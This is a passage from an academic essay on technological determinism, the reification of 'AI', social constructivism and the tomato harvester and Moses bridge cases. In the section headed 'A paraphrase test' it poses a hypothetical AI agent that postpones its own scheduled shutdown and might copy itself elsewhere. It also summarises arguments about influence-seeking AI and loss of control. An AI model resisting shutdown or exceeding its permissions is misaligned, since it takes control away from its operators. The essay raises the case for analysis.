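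The same essay argues that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone who speeds up automation leaves society less time to prepare and has to defend that choice on its merits.

### From invention to use

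Heilbroner had distinguished in 1967 between the question of why technology develops in the order it does and the question of how it shapes the society that uses it. He too cited simultaneous inventions as evidence on the first question. They are little evidence on the second, because people who invent the same device may use it differently.

Printers in China used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg. But Chinese script needs thousands of characters, which were expensive to cast, so most printers kept carving whole pages in wood. In Europe, where a printer needed only a few dozen letters, movable type took over within decades. The gap between having a device and using it is even wider for nuclear weapons, Mechanize's own test case. Several states have built them, but none has exploded one in war since 1945.

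Barnett and colleagues move from invention to use without much argument. They write that AI systems which replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". But if these systems are only likely to be more competitive, it doesn't follow that their creation is inevitable. Even if somebody is certain to create them, employers may not use them for every job. A legislature could require a human judge in criminal trials however well a machine performed. The machines' owners might keep what the machines earn, or voters might tax it.

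Convergence on an invention leads to convergence on its use if competition is so strong that every country or firm that declines to automate loses to those that automate. That may hold for armies and exporters, but it is much less plausible for criminal courts, which do not compete with foreign courts. The essay's argument therefore depends on how far competition reaches, and its historical examples of simultaneous discovery do not show how far it does.

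### Inevitability in the US Senate

Writers described technological change as inevitable long before current AI. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) complained that writers on the coming millennium spoke of inescapable forces and historical laws. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, cited in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), point out that believing in determinism has real consequences. For example, legislators who believe in it may rule out some laws before debating them.

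Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies must lead in it. William Dally of the chip-maker NVIDIA told the subcommittee that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

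Leach reads these remarks as one logic of inevitability that closes off attempts to limit AI, but they seem to be different claims. Dally's reason was that anyone can obtain published algorithms and send software abroad. That concerns how hard it is to recall what companies have already released, and has little bearing on models nobody has trained yet. Blumenthal was predicting what companies and politicians would do. He still wanted regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence.

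Leach's evidence shows that witnesses and senators used the language of inevitability to argue against limits on AI. It is less clear how often they did so, because she presents representative quotations rather than counts, and she gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. She also does not show that the language changed any senator's vote. She does show a contradiction in the industry's case, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would stall it.

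### Warnings that begin "unless we act"

Some scholars also find determinism in warnings about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. The others are a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement of principles by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. The paper concludes that each text treats the future as predetermined unless people adopt the intervention it proposes, and calls MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic".

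But "predetermined unless" is an odd phrase, because it joins two claims that contradict each other. An outcome is inevitable if everything people could realistically do about AI leads to it. A conditional warning means that the present course leads to the outcome but at least one realistic action would avoid it. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and MIRI asks for an international "off switch" because it thinks one would work. DAIR even holds that people can refuse to build harmful systems. If DAIR's statement counts as determinist, it is hard to think of a warning that would not.

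Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger argument when they object that MIRI offers only one remedy. A warning that presents a single remedy can discourage people from looking for others, even if it is not determinist.

The table places Mechanize's essay beside the AI-risk arguments by these standards.

| Argument | Nearest of Bimber's kinds | Hard or soft | What action could change |
|---|---|---|---|
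| Barnett and colleagues | Nomological, with economic incentives added to physical constraints | Hard | The date, but not the outcome |
| Christiano | Unintended consequences, with a normative element in Part I | Soft | The outcome, if people solve intent alignment |
| Kasirzadeh | Unintended consequences | Soft | The outcome, if monitoring catches the build-up of harms in time |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unintended consequences, with one nomological-sounding claim about competition | Mostly soft | The outcome, though nobody has a concrete plan |

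Christiano's Part I has a normative element because people in it gradually replace what they care about with what they can measure. Part II fits none of Bimber's kinds well, because its AI systems pursue influence for themselves, and Bimber was classifying theories about machines that have no aims.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Mechanize when they claim that competition eventually displaces everyone who resists it. Taken alone, that claim implies that no available action would avoid the outcome. Their position stops short of inevitability only because they also think that governments and citizens could change the competitive pressures. If nobody could, their warning would become a claim of inevitability, and a much gloomier one than Mechanize's.

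## "Technology" and "AI" as abstractions credited with agency

When "technology" or "AI" is the subject of a sentence, critics often suspect reification, which means treating an abstraction or a set of human relations as a thing with powers of its own. A mild example is "the market punished the company," which describes investors who each sold their shares for their own reasons as if they were a single agent.

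The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who drew on Karl Marx's account of commodities, wrote that when a relation between people is reified, or treated as a thing, it acquires a "phantom-objectivity" that hides its origin. In *Technology* (2010), the American historian Leo Marx applied this idea to the word "technology". He called the word hazardous because it misleads people about who is responsible for what happens with machines.

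### How "technology" came to cover so much

The word "technology" once had a much narrower meaning. It entered English in the seventeenth century as the name for the study of the practical crafts, or "mechanic arts". The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still used it that way in 1861. When Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81, he spoke of inventions and improvements rather than technology. The modern sense came into use in America around 1900, after Thorstein Veblen and other writers had met it in German social science, and the general public adopted it only in the 1930s.

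Marx thinks people needed a new word because the things they were describing had changed. "Machine" suited a spinning jenny but not a railway, which needed locomotives, tracks and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, trained engineers and brakemen, and rules that standardised track gauges and time zones. The locomotive was essential but was a small part of the whole.

Attitudes had changed too. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued inventions as a means to a freer society. By 1847, when Senator Daniel Webster spoke at the opening of a New Hampshire railway line, many of his listeners would have seen the railway as progress in itself. "Technology" also sounded more respectable than earlier terms. Marx remarks that "mechanic arts" calls to mind men with soiled hands at workbenches, while "technology" suggests educated technicians watching dials.

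Cars show how much the word "technology" can cover. Automotive technology surely includes the engine, the assembly lines and the engineers' knowledge. It may also include the shareholders, the repair shops, the road builders, the steel and rubber industries, and perhaps the oil industry. Marx compares estimating the "impact" of automotive technology on society to estimating the impact of the bone structure on the human body.

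His account suggests why such a wide term can appear to act. It covers managers, investors and engineers, who do act, but most people who hear it picture the most visible object, such as a car or a reactor. They then credit that object with what the whole arrangement, including the people, did. This picture leaves out the owners and managers, who make the important decisions about using most technologies because most are private property.

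Marx's example is the common claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern farming and set off the Great Migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. He objects that this claim diverts attention from the economic and political relations behind these changes. The dates are also wrong, because the migration began around the First World War, decades before mechanical pickers were common.

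Still, inanimate things cause events. "The storm flooded the town" attributes no intentions to the storm, and a cotton-picking machine that does the work of many people can be a cause in the same sense. Marx himself writes that the technological "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations," which makes an abstraction the subject of an active verb. This grammar becomes a mistake only when someone offers the machine as the answer to a question about who decided.

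In the 1997 version of the essay, Marx went further and called the general concept of technology "almost completely vacuous." Land mines, surgical instruments and computer chips have almost nothing in common. He blamed Ellul for equating technology with every act of making or doing, which left the word with little meaning. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Ellul meant only efficient methods, but his notion of efficiency was so loose that it is hard to say which methods it excludes.

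Dafoe defended the word "technology" in his 2015 article on determinism, arguing that it could usefully cover artefacts, techniques and institutions together if it picked out those that work, meaning those that serve some function. A historian could then claim that armies that adopt what works tend to defeat armies that don't, without treating rifles, drill and supply depots separately, and other historians could check the claim. This defence only partly answers Marx, because a thing can work for some people and not for others, as the mechanical cotton picker did for landowners but not for the people who had picked by hand.

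### "AI" as a single thing

The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint about "AI". The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a proposal to fund a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy and three colleagues needed one label for a diverse set of problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces, recommend films or generate text. Bender argues that the shared label creates the illusion of one technology that can learn to do anything, when these are separate systems that people built for different purposes.

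Her argument is right about proteins and faces but weaker for large language models, since a single trained model can translate a letter, summarise a report and write a program. "AI" may therefore not refer to any one coherent thing, even though some of the systems it covers are quite general.

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asks how AI came to seem uncontroversially a thing, despite the many controversies about "it". She does not deny that the techniques exist, but she wants more attention to where people use them and with what effects. She warns that critics who leave the idea of a single AI unchallenged may help to reinforce it, a warning that applies equally to people who fear AI and people who sell it.

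Politicians often credit AI with agency. In Technology and Society, Gregg Zachary discusses an October 2025 video lecture in which Senator Bernie Sanders predicted that AI would have "a transformative impact" and might destroy 100 million American jobs in ten years. Zachary also quotes President Joe Biden, who warned in his January 2025 farewell address that AI "could spawn new threats to our rights." Zachary reads both men as describing AI as a new thing that acts on society from outside, and suggests that Sanders may suffer from a kind of false consciousness.

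That diagnosis seems too harsh. In the same lecture Sanders proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, and he objected to technologies that only enrich a few billionaires. He clearly thinks that people are making choices about AI and could make others. But his talk of "impact" does leave out that employers decide whether to dismiss anyone. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, a reply to Zachary, cite reports that companies often cut staff because they expect AI to make them more efficient. In those cases, "AI took the jobs" is false, because no AI system has yet done the work.

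Schneider's *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”* applies Leo Marx's essay to fears of catastrophe. Schneider complains that fear of a rogue AI lets people forget the politics of arms races, though he does not say they should ignore existential risk. His complaint does not apply to everyone who worries about AI, since arms races are central to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. He also asks his students to avoid the word "technology" and name the particular system they mean, which is good advice for almost any sentence about AI.

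In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is an agent that determines its own future. They expect AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests and goals to the science fiction of the 1990s.

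*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without making AI continuous with past technologies. This seems right, and it also matters for the question of agency. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is not evidence for or against a particular system pursuing aims that nobody gave it, because adoption depends on budgets, staff training and law, while the system's aims depend on how its developers trained it. The idea's origin in fiction is not evidence either, since novelists also described submarines before anyone had built a good one.

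### What a review of 81 papers found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for assumptions of this kind in peer-reviewed research on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for works that mentioned AI along with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts. They excluded 29 of these after a closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

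Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, for example through the Turing test, games such as chess, or lists of abilities in which a machine would have to surpass humans. Many connect loss of control with consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these rather than show how. One paper assumes that an AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Almost none discuss the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that this literature treats AI as a stand-alone autonomous agent and takes its increasing capabilities for granted, which they call a technologically determinist view.

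They do not count how many papers make each assumption, so "considerable" could cover a wide range. They also treat two different ideas, superior capability and consciousness, as parts of one anthropomorphic tendency. In one paper they quote, Dung says a dangerous AI would have to be better than humans at skills such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Engineers can test a system for those skills without deciding whether it is conscious.

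The sample also misses the main structural arguments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for the website Lawfare and Christiano for an online forum, so neither essay would appear among peer-reviewed papers. Kulveit and colleagues published after the search. These arguments are largely about the background conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing, such as competition between firms and states' need for taxes.

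The reviewers welcome one paper, by Leggett, that considers the power of technology companies. Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to capitalism and says that people have built "a corporate market machine" that can manipulate and control them. This replaces AI with capitalism as the abstraction credited with agency.

### A paraphrase test

One way to tell harmless shorthand from a mistake is to rewrite the sentence so that a named person or organisation performs every action, then check what explanation is lost.

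A version of "AI displaces human judgment in lending" that names the people involved might say that an imaginary bank's managers bought a credit-scoring model, set the score below which the bank refuses a loan, and dismissed the staff who used to interview applicants, while the regulator raised no objection. This version explains more than the original. A rejected applicant can learn from it whom to ask about the cut-off score, and a legislator can see at least two places to intervene.

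The story of one bank does lose something, because the original sentence implied that the same thing is happening at many banks, and the story does not explain why. Adding more people to the story explains most of this. Managers at other banks saw that the first bank could approve a loan in minutes, feared losing customers and copied it. This explanation relies on competition, but it still attributes every action to people who had reasons for it.

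Managers can be responsible for a model's results without being able to explain them. Suppose the bank's model marks down anyone who has changed jobs twice in a year, and nobody at the bank knows it. The managers are answerable for the result because they chose to rely on whatever pattern the model had found. But their reasons don't explain why the model penalises job changes. An investigator would have to examine the model and its training data to find out.

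Suppose a company uses a language model as a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks. A manager tells it to move customer records to a new server by Friday. The agent finds a calendar entry for technicians to switch off its machine on Thursday. It moves the appointment to Saturday, although nobody told it to avoid being switched off.

The sentence "The system postponed its shutdown so that it could finish the job" can be rewritten to name the people involved: researchers trained the model to complete tasks, an administrator let it edit the calendar, and a manager set the deadline. All of this is true, and it matters for deciding who was at fault. The administrator, for example, could have refused permission. But none of these people decided to postpone the shutdown, and a full account of their reasons would not include the postponement.

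The rewritten version also leaves out a prediction. If the program had misread the calendar, taking away its access would solve the problem. If its subgoal was to stay on until the job was done, it might try something else, such as copying itself to another machine. The technicians need to know which it was, and they can't learn that from the reasons of the people involved. They could in principle describe the program as billions of numerical operations, but that wouldn't help them decide what to do on Thursday morning.

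None of this requires the program to have feelings. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) that words such as "agent" and "alignment" mix narrow technical definitions with broader, human-like associations. "Subgoal" is open to the same confusion. Here it need only mean a result that the program tends to bring about, by one route or another, because it helps with the assigned task. Experiments are needed to determine whether real systems have such subgoals.

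Describing the program's behaviour does not excuse anybody either. A dog's training and temperament help to explain why it bit a visitor, but the owner is still liable.

### A sector, a process or a running system

The two examples come out differently partly because "AI" can refer to a sector, a process or a particular running system.

As a sector, AI consists of companies and their investors, suppliers and customers. The sentence "AI is lobbying against regulation" uses "AI" in this sense, and Leo Marx's criticism applies fully to it. Lobbyists work for identifiable employers, and a sentence naming those employers would be longer but would explain no less.

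As a process, AI is the spread of automated decisions and work through many organisations. "AI is weakening the link between governments and taxpayers" is a claim about this process, and a list of every employer and official involved would be useless. Economists similarly attribute a fall in the value of savings to inflation without supposing that inflation has intentions, but they must be able to say who raises prices and why. A writer who can't give an equivalent account for AI is open to Marx's criticism. Kulveit and colleagues mostly can, whether or not their account is correct, since they describe firms that cut costs and states that find other sources of revenue.

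A particular running system is a concrete object. It runs on identifiable computers, leaves records of what it did, and usually has an operator who can stop it. Saying that it moved a calendar entry is therefore not reification, which means treating an abstraction or a human relation as an object. Critics can still object that the speaker credits the system with a mind it lacks, but they need evidence about the system to support that objection.

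Arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between these meanings. Someone who says that AI is taking jobs, opposing regulation and resisting shutdown seems to describe one opponent, but employers cut the jobs and lobbyists oppose the regulation. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are AI in the sense of running systems. His claim that training could produce them may be false, but it does not depend on confusing the meanings of "AI".

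## How social constructivists explain technological change, and what Winner replied

Leo Marx wanted writers to name the people behind technological change. Social constructivists developed a method for finding them. Pinch and Bijker (1984) demonstrated it on the history of the bicycle in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*.

Pinch and Bijker adapted their approach from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists came to accept X-rays and to reject N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 but which do not exist. On Bloor's view, a sociologist can't explain the belief in X-rays just by pointing out that X-rays are real. Pinch and Bijker argued similarly that a historian can't explain the success of a machine's design by saying that it worked, because people first had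 to agree on what it was supposed to do.

### The high-wheeler and the air tyre

The method starts by identifying the relevant social groups. A group can be an organisation or people who have never met, but its members must attach the same meaning to the artefact. The standard bicycle of the 1870s and early 1880s was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, which had a very large front wheel and a small rear one. Its riders were mostly young men with money who rode for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not "in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Pinch and Bijker also count the anti-cyclists as a relevant group. They threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

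The researcher then looks for interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups see different problems and uses in the same artefact. The Ordinary's pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference. At sixty turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel travels at about ten miles an hour and a 40-inch wheel at about seven, so young men who wanted speed wanted bigger wheels. As late as 1892, the Rudge Ordinary had a 56-inch front wheel.

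Women and older men saw the same machine as a hazard, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel and a large stone could throw him over the handlebars. Designers who shared this view lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back, which led to bicycles such as the Xtraordinary (1878) and Lawson's Bicyclette (1879).

The sociologist Michael Mulkay remarked that it is easy to show that television means different things to different people, but much harder to show that they disagree about what counts as a working television set. Pinch and Bijker think the bicycle passes this harder test, because the two interpretations of it led engineers to build different machines.

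The next step is to follow the controversy. Some groups wanted speed and others wanted safety. Engineers offered rival solutions to the same problem and fought over patents. People also disagreed on moral questions, such as whether a woman on a high-wheeler should wear a skirt or trousers. A new design could settle such a dispute, but so could a court or a change in attitudes.

Finally, the researcher explains closure, which is when the controversy ends and the design settles. In rhetorical closure, someone persuades a group that its problem is solved. Advertisements for the Facile, a lower version of the high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", and a reader who believed them had no reason to ask for further changes.

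The air tyre is Pinch and Bijker's example of closure by redefinition, in which an artefact becomes the answer to a different problem. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on the small wheels of the new safety bicycles. Some engineers thought it ugly and likely to slip on mud, and others preferred to put springs in the frame or saddle. Sporting cyclists did not care much about vibration. According to *The Social Construction*, another set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the tyre's speed won over the groups that mattered. By 1898 people took for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

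### What the bicycle case refutes

Pinch and Bijker show that people at the time saw the different bicycle designs as serious rivals. Older histories arranged some of these designs in a single line of improvement and treated the others as curiosities. But manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers, whereas Lawson's Bicyclette, which is prominent in the older histories, failed commercially.

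This is good evidence against the idea that the bicycle developed along a single path because of technical merit alone. Engineers could not rank the designs until someone had decided whether the bicycle was for racing or for safe everyday travel. Ellul's ranking of methods by efficiency has the same problem.

But physical facts still mattered. If the air tyre had been slower, redefinition would not have sold it to racers. The case also does not show that a different bicycle could have lasted. People argued about the design for nineteen years, but the low-wheeled, chain-driven bicycle then spread around the world, so the founders of Mechanize could call the argument a delay. To answer them, a historian would need more than evidence of disagreement. An example of a country where riders settled on a different design and kept it would be much more persuasive.

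The method also explains little of what happens after a design has settled. Historians can use it to explain why the safety bicycle became the standard design without asking how it changed women's lives or the roads.

### Winner's objections

Winner's first complaint in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) was that constructivists had become so interested in where technologies come from that they neglected what technologies do to people.

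Winner's earlier essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), describes the kind of effects that social constructivists might miss. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and others bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A study that stopped when the harvester's design settled would omit these effects. That would be reasonable if other scholars studied them, but it would not show that they were unimportant.

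Winner also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A researcher who studies only the groups that argued over a design will overlook people who had no chance to argue. In his 1980 essay, Winner describes how, until disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, architects and engineers routinely produced buses, buildings and pavements that many of them could not use. He attributes this mostly to neglect. A researcher would have found little controversy to study, because the people with the strongest objection had no say in the design.

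Winner's third objection was that constructivists focus too narrowly on the immediate interests of the groups they study. He thought that older economic and cultural patterns might explain why those groups existed and what they were able to want. In the tomato case, nobody appears to have plotted against small farmers, and two researchers who studied the controversy explicitly said that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. But agricultural research at American public universities had tended to favour large agribusiness for decades, which Winner compares to a deck of cards stacked long in advance.

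Finally, Winner objected that constructivists avoid judging the technologies they describe. Neutrality about who was right is useful in the sociology of science because it stops historians from treating truth as a sufficient explanation of belief. Winner saw much less reason for it in disputes about how people should live. A scholar who records what growers, engineers and dismissed farmworkers each thought of the harvester may never say whether the university should have developed it.

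This last objection seems the weakest as a criticism of the method. Someone can use Pinch and Bijker's findings to argue for a better design even if Pinch and Bijker don't make that argument. Winner's complaint about missing groups is more serious, because leaving groups out could make the explanation itself wrong.

### Who was in the room

Klein and Kleinman (2002) developed that complaint in *The Social Construction of Technology*, starting with how constructivists find their groups. In a later book, Bijker recommended a "snowball" method, in which the researcher asks a few participants who else was involved, then asks the people they name the same question. Klein and Kleinman point out that participants may never mention the people they shut out. In the bicycle case, labourers could not afford some of the earliest machines, so manufacturers had no commercial reason to consider what they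 wanted.

Their best example is the fluorescent lamp, which Bijker had also studied. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies agreed on a high-intensity lamp, although a proposed high-efficiency lamp would have let households buy less electricity. Bijker reports that the manufacturers knew they could not promote lighting without the electricity companies' help, and that "the public was not informed". Klein and Kleinman object that he mentions these facts only in passing. In their view, the manufacturers' dependence on the electricity companies and the exclusion of consumers may explain the result better than what the participants thought about lamps.

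Klein and Kleinman call such conditions structures, meaning formal and informal rules that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. Structures affect who can organise and who gets into the meetings where designers make decisions. They also affect closure, because a firm may accept a design it dislikes from a partner it depends on. The argument is convincing for the lamp, though Klein and Kleinman mostly reinterpret other people's research and do not test their explanation against new evidence.

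Constructivists accepted part of this criticism. Klein and Kleinman acknowledge that Pinch had joined in the criticism by 1996, and that Bijker's later account of the bicycle gives more space to manufacturers, Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Bijker also introduced the "technological frame", a group's shared goals, theories and rules of thumb, which make some solutions easier to think of than others. He described his concepts as aids to research that researchers should not apply mechanically. Klein and Kleinman reply that other concepts might then work just as well.

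Klein and Kleinman are more critical of a 1996 article about early cars by Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline, which they say suggests that rural opposition faded because the advantages of cars became clear. That explanation is close to the appeal to technical merit that Pinch had rejected in 1984. It also leaves out the money and organisation that car makers had and their opponents may have lacked.

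Constructivism can still be politically useful, because people who learn that a design was once open to debate may be more willing to challenge it. But Dotson thinks constructivists spent too much effort refuting a law-like determinism that few scholars held, when they could have asked why so many citizens find determinism believable. Hess replied in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (2015) that beliefs are only part of the explanation. Companies and wealthy donors paid for think tanks and public relations firms that spread the idea that innovators should not need permission, and a scholar who studied only the idea would overlook these funders and organizations.

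### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner wrote in 1980 that Moses had deliberately made about two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for twelve-foot buses, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually depended on public transport, could not use his parkways, which limited their access to Jones Beach, a public park. Winner took the motive from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which attributed the design to class and racial prejudice.

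The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that the rules for parkways already prohibited buses and other commercial vehicles, and that buses could take other roads to Jones Beach. In *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?*, published the same year, the British sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper presented a timetable for buses to Jones Beach and compared Winner's account to an urban legend, a story that people repeat because it makes its point so well.

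Neither article proves that Moses had innocent motives. A legislature can repeal a ban on buses much more easily than it can raise two hundred bridges, so a prejudiced planner might have wanted low bridges as well as a ban. In 2017, the urban historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower on average than those on comparable parkways north of the city. A prejudiced motive is therefore still plausible. But Winner also claimed that the bridges kept people away, and he did not give the evidence about bus routes and beach visitors needed to support that.

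Woolgar and Cooper were more sceptical, concluding that no evidence could finally settle what the bridges did. This seems too pessimistic, because whether buses reached Jones Beach in the 1930s is an ordinary historical question that a timetable from that decade would largely answer.

Winner's general argument does not depend on the bridges. A flight of steps keeps out someone in a wheelchair whatever the architect intended, and there is much better evidence for the effects of the tomato harvester. Constructivists have had their facts disputed too. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton challenged parts of Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, and they published a reply.

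### How to study AI deployment

A constructivist study of AI would have to start with a particular system in a particular place. Suppose a city welfare office buys a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. The researcher would ask what officials, caseworkers, the vendor and claimants each count as success. Officials may want to recover more money per investigator, while claimants may care most that their payments aren't interrupted by mistake. If the model wrongly flags many honest people, the vendor might describe this as caution, which would be closure by redefinition.

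Klein and Kleinman's criticisms suggest that the researcher would also need to know who attended the meetings about the purchase, whether a budget deadline forced a decision, and whether the office could manage without the vendor. Claimants might have no organisation to represent them, so the researcher would have to look for them even if nobody at the office mentioned them.

Closure may also be temporary. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen (1993) questioned Pinch and Bijker's idea of a stable design. According to Klein and Kleinman, he attributed the continual redesign of mountain bikes to flexible production methods. A vendor can replace a model far more often than a factory can change a bicycle. To answer Winner's first objection, the researcher would also have to return after several years and find out who had lost payments and whether the caseworkers could still do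 the job without the model.

Such a study could contradict some claims about loss of control. For example, a single office that withdrew an AI system after adopting it would refute the claim that no organisation can do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that people will lose influence as institutions stop needing them. A hundred offices where caseworkers successfully demanded changes would not refute this, because those offices still need caseworkers. If the caseworkers won by threatening to strike, the result would support the argument, since a strike works only while the employer depends on the strikers.

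A better test would compare offices that had automated different amounts of the same work, and record how often caseworkers and claimants got the system changed. If caseworkers and claimants succeeded as often in the most automated offices as in the least, this would count against the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. The researchers would have to allow for the possibility that managers automated most where the staff were already weak. The results might also not hold for a whole economy or state, because even a fully automated office would answer to an elected council.

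## Whether trained AI systems fit an account made for designed artifacts

Constructivists developed their methods by studying bicycles, lamps and cars, which people design part by part. Those methods may not work as well for AI systems that people train. For example, a researcher studying a welfare office's model can find out who bought it and what they hoped it would do, but it may be much harder to find out why the model flags one claimant and not another, since nobody wrote that behaviour into it.

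Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, illustrate the usual method with the collapse of the Cypress Structure, a double-decked stretch of highway in Oakland, California. An earthquake brought it down in October 1989 and killed many motorists trapped between the decks. The concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones. Engineers had known and worried about this, but the authorities had postponed strengthening the pillars for lack of money, which was due to political decisions about spending and taxes. Bijker and Law think all technologies result from trade-offs like these, and so "might have been otherwise."

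Someone who doubts that this works for AI could argue as follows:

1. Constructivists explain an artefact's properties by tracing them to people's choices.
2. The developers of a trained system choose its data, its objective and its tests, but they do not specify the behaviour that results.
3. Some of the system's properties therefore trace to nobody's choice, and constructivists cannot explain them.

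The first premise is a little too strong, because Bijker and Law also count raw materials and ideas about the natural world among the things that shape a technology. The word "trace" is a bigger problem. Nobody chose the collapse of the Cypress Structure, but Bijker and Law can easily trace it to decisions because engineers understand how missing rods lead to a collapse. If trained systems are different, it is probably because nobody can say how the choices people made led to the systems' behaviour.

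### Akrich's script

In a chapter of the same book, the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers make guesses about an object's future users, including their skills, tastes and motives, and build those guesses into the object. She calls the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out who will do what.

Akrich's main example is a solar lighting kit for poorer countries, which a French government agency commissioned partly to help French makers of solar cells find a market. The kit consisted of a panel, a battery and a lamp. Its designers wanted it to work under all circumstances and feared that users would damage it, so they chose nonstandard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a separate switch. When Akrich went to Africa, she found that people could not easily alter the wires to suit their rooms or buy new lamps outside the capital. Many could hardly reach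 the only switch, which was on the lamp.

Users don't always follow the script. In French Polynesia, similar kits had a regulator that cut the current when the battery ran low, often while people were watching television. Electricians got tired of evening calls and fitted a fuse that let customers bypass the regulator.

Even so, the kit's designers could have given a reason for every odd feature. Direct current was cheaper than alternating current, for example, and short wires wasted less power. When a language model gives a strange answer, there is often no such reason for its developers to find.

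### Where choices enter training

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its size and layout and collect the text it will learn from. At first the numbers are more or less random. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

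The engineers also choose the objective, which is usually to minimise a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. Suppose the passage is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the next word is "Austin". If the network gives "Austin" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At 0.8, it is about 0.2. For a given probability, the penalty is the same whether the network first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the sentence.

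Researchers therefore have to investigate afterwards how a model gets its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with the Dallas question on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did work out the state, though it also used a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues had also expected the model to improvise rhyming verse, but it often picked the rhyme before starting the line.

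In post-training, developers train the model further so that it acts as an assistant. They give it examples of good answers, or reward answers that people or another model rate highly. Then they test it and decide whether to release it. They or their customers may also fine-tune it by training it a little more on a smaller set of examples.

People make choices at each of these stages, but they don't choose the model's billions of numbers. An engineer could read all of them and learn almost nothing about what the model will do. So the second premise is true, at least if "specify" means the same thing here as it does for a plug.

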